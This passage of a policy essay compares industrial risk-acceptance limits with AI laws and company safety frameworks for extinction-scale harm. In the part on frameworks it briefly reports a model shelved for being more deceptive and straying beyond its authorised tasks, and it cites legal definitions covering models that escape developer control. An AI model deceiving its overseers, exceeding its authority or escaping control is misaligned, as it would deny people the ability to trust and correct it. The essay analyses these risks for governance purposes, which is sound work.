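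These are sensible uses of the chart, and they suggest that it works for small numbers of deaths, but they don't test the part between 1,000 and 5,000. Hong Kong's two deadliest landslides of 1972 killed 71 and 67 people, and the intense scrutiny region starts at 1,000 deaths, about 14 times the larger toll. Engineers could use the chart for another 27 years without learning whether 5,000 deaths was a good place for the ceiling.

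Australia's committee on large dams took the opposite approach to very large death tolls. It set a frequency floor in its 2003 guidelines. For new dams, the tolerated frequency falls to one in a million per year at 100 deaths and stays there, so a dam that could kill 10,000 people has the same limit as one that could kill 100. The usual defence is that engineers can't show a dam to be much safer than that. This is a reasonable point about dams, but it concerns what engineers can demonstrate, not how much risk people should accept. Applied to eight billion deaths, the floor would allow 8,000 expected deaths per year, Hong Kong's ceiling would allow eight per year, and the extended Dutch line would allow about one every eight trillion years. With results this far apart, it would be strange to call any one of these the established standard for extinction.

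### A top class with no upper limit

Many organisations plot risks on a grid instead of using a curve. They sort each risk into a class for likelihood and a class for severity. The highest severity class usually has a lower limit but no upper one.

Britain's official list of emergencies, the *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, scores impact from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). A "moderate" impact, scored 3, means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Each limit is five times the one before, so "significant" ends at 1,000 deaths and "catastrophic" covers everything above that. An accident with 1,001 deaths and one with eight billion get the same score, though the second would kill about eight million times as many people. If the limits kept rising fivefold, the scale would need nine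 more classes to reach eight billion.

In practice, the scale probably stops well below eight billion deaths. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition explained that officials concentrate on harm within Britain, even when an event starts abroad. By that method, if everyone in the world died, the score would mostly reflect the roughly 70 million deaths in Britain.

The top class also mixes different kinds of harm. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) bases the score on the most severe of seven types of impact, which include deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The 2026 edition raised water supply failure to "catastrophic" because of its effects on essential services. Water supply failure now shares a box on the grid with a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill.

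The likelihood scale is also open-ended. Its lowest class covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance of happening within the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. This threshold is about one in 2,500 per year, or 400,000 times Hong Kong's cut-off. A disaster expected once in 10,000 years would therefore fall in the same class as one expected once in a trillion years.

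Officials never place most extremely unlikely disasters on the grid, because they assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and discard highly unlikely versions first. Under an earlier version of the method, they could leave out a scenario, and place it under review, if it had less than a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The document also gives this threshold as 0.00001%, but that is one in ten million. Kent's asteroid, at one in 100 million per year, would fall below either figure.

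This is acceptable in a list meant to help people prepare for emergencies. The government keeps stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in many kinds of disaster, and it doesn't need separate plans for 20 million deaths and 70 million. The same grid would be a flawed way to decide whether to allow a dangerous project, because reducing the possible deaths from eight billion to 1,001 would not improve the developer's score.

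The risk of extinction from AI isn't on the register's grid. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country, and assesses it separately by a different method. It does consider how AI might worsen emergencies on the list, such as cyber attacks.

AI safety researchers use open classes too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews these researchers' attempts to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One influential framework defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer who follows it has to argue that such harm is unlikely, but doesn't have to show that eight billion deaths are any less likely than 8,000.

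### When expected loss has no limit

Adding more classes would fix the grid, but not a calculation in which the harm has no upper limit. The economist Martin Weitzman examined this problem in "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009), where he called his result the "dismal theorem".

The theorem assumes that harm grows without limit as people's consumption, meaning everything they have to live on, falls towards zero, as many standard economic models do. It also assumes that extreme outcomes don't become rare quickly enough to compensate. Weitzman thought this followed from having limited data. Someone who can't be sure how widely outcomes vary has to allow for the possibility that they vary much more than they have appeared to so far, which makes extreme outcomes more likely in the model. Under both assumptions, the expected loss is infinite.

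Suppose, for example, that harm equals one divided by consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. Halving consumption then doubles the harm. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves people with half of what they have now, and smaller chances of disasters that leave a quarter, an eighth and so on. The table shows how much all these disasters add to expected harm.

| Chance of each further halving, compared with the one before | Modeller stops at an eighth of today's consumption | Stops at about a thousandth | Stops at about a millionth | Never stops |
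|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Infinite |
| 75% | 0.10 | 2.3 | 133 | Infinite |

In the middle row, each successive disaster is twice as bad and half as likely, so every step adds the same 0.02 and the total never stops growing. In the bottom row, each step adds more than the one before, and the total depends almost entirely on the worst disaster the modeller includes.

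The first column is the most troubling part of the table. If the modeller stops at an eighth of today's consumption, the three assumptions give results within a factor of two of each other, but at a millionth the results differ by a factor of about 1,300. The available evidence comes mostly from disasters no larger than a fall to an eighth, so it may not show which assumption is right.

The main reply is that the harm must have a limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's assumption implies that society would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin. But people cross roads and take dangerous jobs for better pay, so they evidently don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. If the harm from extinction is terrible but finite, the expected harm is finite too.

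This reply is right about the infinity, for much the same reasons that count against the ruin argument. But somebody still has to choose the limit. Nobody could live on a thousandth of today's consumption, so that choice is a judgment about how bad extinction is. In the bottom row, moving the limit from a thousandth to a millionth makes the expected harm nearly 60 times greater. Weitzman set a limit based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and argued that the answer then depended on a number that was very hard to estimate.

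A simple count of deaths avoids the problem, because the number of people is finite. A site that is on Hong Kong's 10⁻³/N line at every death toll up to 1,000 has about 0.0075 expected deaths per year. Extending the line to eight billion deaths raises the total only to about 0.023. But with a frequency floor, the largest accident accounts for most of the expected deaths.

The dismal theorem is therefore a weaker argument against extending the line than it first appears. A criterion line sets a separate limit for each number of deaths, so checking whether a project meets it does not require adding up the expected loss. The theorem causes difficulty later, when the owner of a project below the line has to decide whether another safety measure is worth its cost.

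### Infinite severity in a safety case

Feakins and colleagues describe this difficulty for AI. Engineers normally assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a company could choose to release the model once the measures needed to reduce the risk further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

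But the ALARP test compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes extinction even slightly less likely has infinite value, so its cost can never be disproportionate. The company would have to keep paying for safety measures until it had taken every one that was physically possible. ALARP therefore gives the company a stopping point only if someone has already decided that extinction is finitely bad.

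Suppose a safety measure would halve a yearly extinction risk of one in a billion. That would prevent four expected deaths per year among eight billion people. At $7 million per death, the measure is worth $28 million per year, or $560 million with the factor of 20 from the landslide criteria. A large AI company could afford that. If the company also counts Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives, the measure prevents 50 million expected deaths per year and is worth $350 trillion per year even without that factor, about three times the world's annual output. The ALARP test can be applied in both cases, but it doesn't specify which lives to count.

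If the criteria have no upper line for extinction, a company can't know whether its project falls in the ALARP region.

### Who decides when the chart does not

If a project falls outside the criteria, its developer can't claim to have met them, nor can an opponent claim that the developer has broken them. Someone has to decide by other means whether to allow the project, much as the US Army Corps of Engineers scrutinises its most extreme levee cases and Hong Kong's environment officials once wanted senior colleagues to decide on breaches.

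The Geotechnical Engineering Office accepts that even ordinary risk criteria involve social and political judgement as well as science. Feakins and colleagues similarly write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. They also say that the "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for the hazard, decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. These two statements are fairly compatible for a nuclear plant, where a regulator can overrule the operator, but less so for extinction, because the company that owns the risk is deciding for eight billion people and no regulator represents all of them.

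It is also unclear where the criteria stop applying. TU Delft's general formula for a limit line has no vertical cut-off, so it gives a limit for any number of deaths. The right-hand edge of a chart is often only a drafting choice, and if the criteria ended there, a developer could escape them by making the worst possible accident larger. Hong Kong's rule is even harder to read as ending at the edge of the chart, because it covers 1,000 or more deaths with no upper end. The argument that the criteria do not cover accidents this large has to rest on what officials had in mind when they wrote the rule.

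The criteria also apply to accidents larger than those shown on the charts. An F-N curve counts accidents with N *or more* deaths, so an event that kills eight billion people also has to meet HSE's limit of one in 5,000 per year for 50 or more deaths. A 10% chance of extinction, spread over 50 years, is about one in 500 per year, which is ten times that limit. This comparison depends only on accepting that killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 50 people, so it doesn't require extending a line or deciding how bad extinction is.

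An ordinary chart can therefore show that an extinction risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. The lack of a limit for extinction matters only once the risk is below the limits for smaller accidents, and common estimates for AI are far above those limits. If those estimates are right, the fact that the criteria were written for chemical plants is not a reason to be more lenient with AI.

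A more practical objection is that having no limit has the same effect as permission when people may go ahead unless someone stops them. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes one approach to land-use planning in which officials set safety distances based on a list of reference scenarios. Larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank, "are not considered". Developers may then build as though officials had judged a tank collapse acceptable, even though they haven't.

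By contrast, Hong Kong's Airport Authority needed a permit for its aviation fuel project, so its failure to assess the total loss of a tank stopped the project until a new report was approved.

AI development in the United States is closer to the Danish example. Companies generally don't need a permit to train a more capable model, so the nonprofits that want to stop them had to go to court. If the criteria don't cover extinction, the companies can continue while others debate who should decide.

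Someone who holds that the criteria do not cover this case can answer this objection by adding a rule that nobody may proceed until a legitimate body has decided. But that rule is a temporary prohibition and needs its own defence. Its supporters would have to explain which projects are dangerous enough to be held back, who is entitled to lift the prohibition, and what should happen if the body never decides.

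## What AI laws and company frameworks do with the largest harms

The main AI laws and company frameworks contain no limit like Hong Kong's. Several of them use a number of deaths, but only to define which risks count as catastrophic. A company takes on duties once a possible accident exceeds that number, and those duties do not increase with the size of the accident. Some of the rules are worded as prohibitions, but they leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. In practice, they therefore come closest to the reading in which the criteria do not determine whether a risk of extinction is tolerable.

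### The promise in Seoul

The strongest language is in the voluntary commitments that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

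Like Hong Kong's ceiling, the Seoul text lets safeguards count. But Hong Kong's officials chose the number of deaths and the frequency, while the Seoul text has no numbers. Companies may base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. They should explain their choice and take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The wording would not rule out a threshold of a 10% yearly chance of a million deaths.

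The UK government announced the agreement in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which quotes Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced models. She called these thresholds "red lines" where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". A company that reaches one may therefore continue once it has adequate safeguards, and the company decides whether they are adequate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said that governments would obviously have to add regulation.

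*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had committed to publishing one but had not done so.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,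 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

HSE's best-known point for societal risk also concerns 50 deaths, but HSE sets a frequency of one in 5,000 per year. California's definition gives no frequency and instead requires a "material" risk. This probably excludes very small chances, as a cut-off frequency would, but nobody knows what the cut-off is. A one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths might well be immaterial. The same chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a court couldn't tell from the definition whether the larger toll makes such a small chance material.

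The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk and review their safeguards before deployment. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Any developer the law covers, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

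None of these duties forbids a release. Suppose one company finds a 1% chance that its model will kill 60 people, and another finds a 1% chance that its model will kill everyone. Both companies have the same duties, even though the expected deaths are 0.6 for the first model and 80 million for the second.

The law could still stop a release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises to halt development at a certain point, continuing past that point breaks the law. But Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, that fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also withdraw the promise, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

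New York's original 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. This came closer to a legal ban on large harms than anything in the Californian law. But however large the harm, the risk also had to be unreasonable, and courts often judge that by comparing a danger with the burden of avoiding it.

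In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that replaced the earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

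The final act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts, and the company doesn't have to show that its model is safe. This makes the statement closer to a business registration than to the permit that Hong Kong's Airport Authority needed for its fuel depot.

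Both states count harm per incident, as an F-N curve does. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 1,000 incidents would stay under the limit, though 40,000 people would have died. New York also excludes falls in the value of shares from property damage, so a stock market crash caused by AI would not count.

Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends all three states for starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to ban a list of capabilities by law, but a weaker objection to a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Koessler and colleagues make this point in favour of risk thresholds, since a regulator can fix the limit and let companies find new ways to meet it.

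### European and American guidance

The European Union comes closer to requiring a yes-or-no decision. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, published in 2025. Under the code, a company sets and justifies acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as tiers based on what a model can do. It should proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The EU's AI Office could object that a company had justified its criteria badly, but the code sets no maximum number of deaths and no maximum probability.

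The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks sufficiently. Taken literally, this forbids any chance of catastrophe, since NIST specifies no probability. But NIST gives catastrophic risks as one example of an unacceptable level of risk, so it probably meant substantial risks. NIST also advises organisations to define their own risk tolerances, though Koessler and colleagues point out that it gives little guidance on how to do so.

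### What the companies say they will prevent

Company frameworks vary much more than the laws do. The table compares five of them, using the 2025 wording that Stelling and colleagues quote or describe.

| Company | Harm described | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Halts further development at "critical" capability levels |
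| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm that the model makes much easier to cause | Pauses training of more capable models, and withdraws a released model as a last resort |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Stops development if safeguards fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" the harm |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | May temporarily shut down a system if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |
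| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | No clear, binding commitment |

None of the five specifies an acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI's definition is the most precise about the size of the harm, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI would release a model with a one-in-100 chance of killing thousands of people, or only one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

In practice, the companies rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's critical level for AI that improves itself is one of the few defined with numbers. A model reaches it if it can produce a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and can keep that up for several months. Researchers could test for this, but the threshold doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability, so someone still has to argue that a model just below it is safe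 enough. That argument might depend on how the model would be used, who could get access to it and what could go wrong.

A capability threshold therefore serves more as a trigger for safeguards or closer review than as a limit on risk. Two models could cross the same threshold and create very different risks if one company guards its model well and the other lets anyone download it. Koessler and colleagues would similarly use computation only as an early filter for models that deserve scrutiny. The amount of computation is a poor measure of danger by itself, but officials can measure it before training begins.

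### Where the largest harms drop out

The frameworks are least specific about scenarios that might kill everyone. xAI's limit of 100 deaths applies to misuse by people, and the company set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind defined capability levels for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, but it called those levels exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out risks from autonomous and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature.

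These are partly admissions that the science is weak. A company that can test whether a model would help with weapons, but not whether it would escape control, can reasonably set more precise limits for weapons, though its most precise limits then apply to the smaller disasters.

Some clauses also loosen the limits when competitors are careless. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic could then argue that its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has much the same effect. Koessler and colleagues think that for existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk that a model causes. But they warn that if companies take into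 account how they expect competitors to behave, each could be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

Hong Kong also judges each depot separately, but an owner there can't justify a looser limit by pointing out that the depot next door is just as dangerous.

### A score of 18%

Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. These four areas are weighted equally. One researcher gave the first scores for the governance criteria and another for the rest. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

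Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

On risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the rest less than 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and hardly any described asking outsiders what level to choose. Some companies do use likelihood to rank risks. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and a measure of how observable a risk is, and Cohere rates the likelihood of different harms from low to very high. But neither turns these ratings into a limit on the probability of a large disaster.

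The percentages are less reliable than the finding about probability, because any reader can check whether a framework contains a maximum probability for a given level of harm. SaferAI's researchers chose the criteria and weights behind the percentages, and they scored published promises without checking what companies do internally. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, from the Emirati company G42, which came third. Rankings vary with the method used. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% because it also looked at matters such as research and testing.

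The low scores make it hard for an outsider to know what level of risk the companies accept, or to notice if it rises, but they don't prove that the level is high. For example, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. The company's model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic has also changed its framework since the evaluation, releasing a new version in February 2026 that dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change was one of the complaints in a public statement against the company organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Even if a unilateral pause would achieve little, a limit on accident size that a company can remove when it becomes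 expensive offers much less protection than one that only a government can change.

Companies sometimes hold back a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

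OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a valuable product, so its standards had some effect on its decisions. But the reported reasons concerned the model's behaviour and included no estimate of how many people it might kill or how likely that was. OpenAI had also already built the model by then. If the main danger is that a model escapes during training or internal use, cancelling the release comes too late. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

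### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to start from the harm when setting capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it accepts, then trace how a model could cause the harm, and finally set its thresholds at the capabilities that would push the risk over the limit.

Suppose a company accepts an increase of one in 10,000 per year in the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that one group every ten years would attempt such an attack with the model's help. The model may then raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points (10⁻⁴ / 0.1 = 10⁻³). The company would look for the level of biological skill at which a model gives that much help and set the capability threshold there, with a margin for error.

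If the line were extended with a slope of −1, the limit for an attack that kills eight billion people would be eight million times lower than for one that kills 1,000. If attempts at the larger attack were as frequent as attempts at the smaller one, an AI model could raise a group's chance of success by no more than about one in eight billion. A company would effectively have to show that its model gave no help at all.

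The starting limit is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to copy their limits from other industries or countries. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, they cite a 2020 survey in which the acceptable frequency ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The loosest limit came from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company that copied an established limit could therefore choose among figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000, even before extending the limit to larger death tolls.

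It would also have to decide which harms to count together. American regulators used to set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. Separate limits for each kind of AI risk would add up in the same way. The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year might suit companies' business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that period.

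Their proposal still wouldn't automatically forbid anything. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a strict rule. If a model exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that was too loose by its own risk estimates, if the benefits were large or it had good reason to distrust the estimates. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

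### Intolerable risks and red lines

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to specify the thresholds that the Seoul companies had promised. They urge companies and governments to set "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurs, without waiting for complete data. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models, discrimination and economic disruption. Companies would have to prevent risks above the threshold rather than respond only after people had been harmed.

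A model can produce discriminatory decisions without killing anyone, so on this approach a risk can be intolerable without a large death toll. This makes the proposal broader than a ceiling on deaths, but it also means that "intolerable" no longer refers only to the largest disasters. Where to set such limits was still an open question a year later. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) include risk criteria, risk acceptance and deployment decisions among the unresolved problems they review in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and warn that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management.

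The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urges governments to set firmer limits. It asks them to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. It leaves the list to governments but gives examples, including bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that pass themselves off as human.

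These examples are all bans on activities, like the proposed prohibition of superintelligence, but the harms involved differ greatly in size. A nuclear launch could kill many millions of people, while a chatbot that pretends to be human may kill nobody. The bans are stricter than the "red lines" of the Seoul commitments. A company that reaches a Seoul threshold can continue if it adds enough safeguards, but a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply whatever safeguards were added.

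## Whether such low frequencies can be demonstrated

A limit on the probability of a disaster is useful only if somebody can tell whether a project meets it. Hong Kong's ceiling allows a site that could kill 1,000 people if such an accident is expected less than once in a billion years. If nobody could show that an accident is that rare, the ceiling would in effect prohibit every such site.

Operating experience alone can't demonstrate such low frequencies. If an accident hasn't happened in n years of operation, statisticians can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n per year. To show that the frequency is below one in a billion per year, a site would need three billion years without an accident, or a thousand identical sites would need three million years each. Anyone who claims such a low frequency therefore relies on an argument, usually one based on a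 model that combines the frequencies of more common events.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens to a tiny probability once people allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

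P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the report's own figure of one in a billion. The rest of the formula multiplies the chance that the argument is flawed by the chance of catastrophe in that case, and neither number can come from the report.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, again at 1 in 1,000. The total is

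10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This total is 1,000 times the report's figure and, if these are yearly chances, 1,000 times Hong Kong's cut-off. Almost all of the risk comes from the possible flaw, so extra safety equipment that only lowered the calculated figure would hardly reduce it. If engineers cut the calculated figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, the total would fall by about 0.1%.

The same formula applies when experts call a catastrophe impossible. They have shown only that P(X|A) is zero, and P(X) can still be above zero. For ordinary risks the correction is too small to matter, since it might turn a 10% chance into 10.001%.

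Doubt about the argument behind a very low risk figure pushes the estimate up. Ord and colleagues accept that, for probabilities in general, a mistake could just as easily make the true risk lower than the report's figure. But a figure of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could ever show that anything is safe enough. One answer is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each show that a catastrophe is practically impossible, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the total chance is about one in a billion. Hong Kong's cut-off could therefore just be met in principle, though limits like Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ would need several more arguments. This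 calculation requires the arguments to be independent. If both use the same theory, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total is at least 10⁻⁷.

### How often careful work is wrong

Ord and colleagues looked at records of scientific mistakes to estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and journals don't retract every flawed paper.

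They also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the planet.
- **Model.** The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
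- **Calculation.** Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

Ord and colleagues use the hospital figures to suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error per simple calculation for risk assessors, who have more time than hospital staff to check their work.

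These records make it hard to believe that a long safety argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a mistake. They are much less informative about the other number in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if there is a mistake. Many mistakes are harmless. One that turns 1 × 10⁻⁹ into 2 × 10⁻⁹ makes the argument flawed but leaves the danger tiny. Counting every mistake, rather than only serious ones, therefore requires a higher error rate and a lower chance of catastrophe given a mistake. The result of 10⁻⁶ only illustrates what might follow from plausible guesses.

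### Two colliders

The safety case for the Brookhaven collider was flawed because it relied on the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which physicists had reached in about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, more than a million times the bound.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the wider argument from cosmic rays, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. People can only observe a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the time at which planets like the Earth form, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year.

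This is good evidence that experts overlook serious gaps, but the flaw didn't mean that the collider was more dangerous than people had thought. The corrected bound was 2,000 times lower than the old one.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was then completing, worried that it might create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied with three arguments, each meant to work if the ones before it failed. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars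 that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure but don't think the report settles the matter. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total chance of disaster must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given that flaw must be below 0.15%. They think nobody can justify such a low figure without further argument. Hong Kong's cut-off would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.001%.

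They may be too strict here. There was little reason to expect a collider to destroy the Earth even before the safety report, and a mistake in the report wouldn't change that. But it is hard to get from "little reason to expect it" to a probability as low as 0.001%.

Some critics objected that the same reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

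### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft manufacturers routinely claim failure probabilities of one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures, which kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour for each type of failure.

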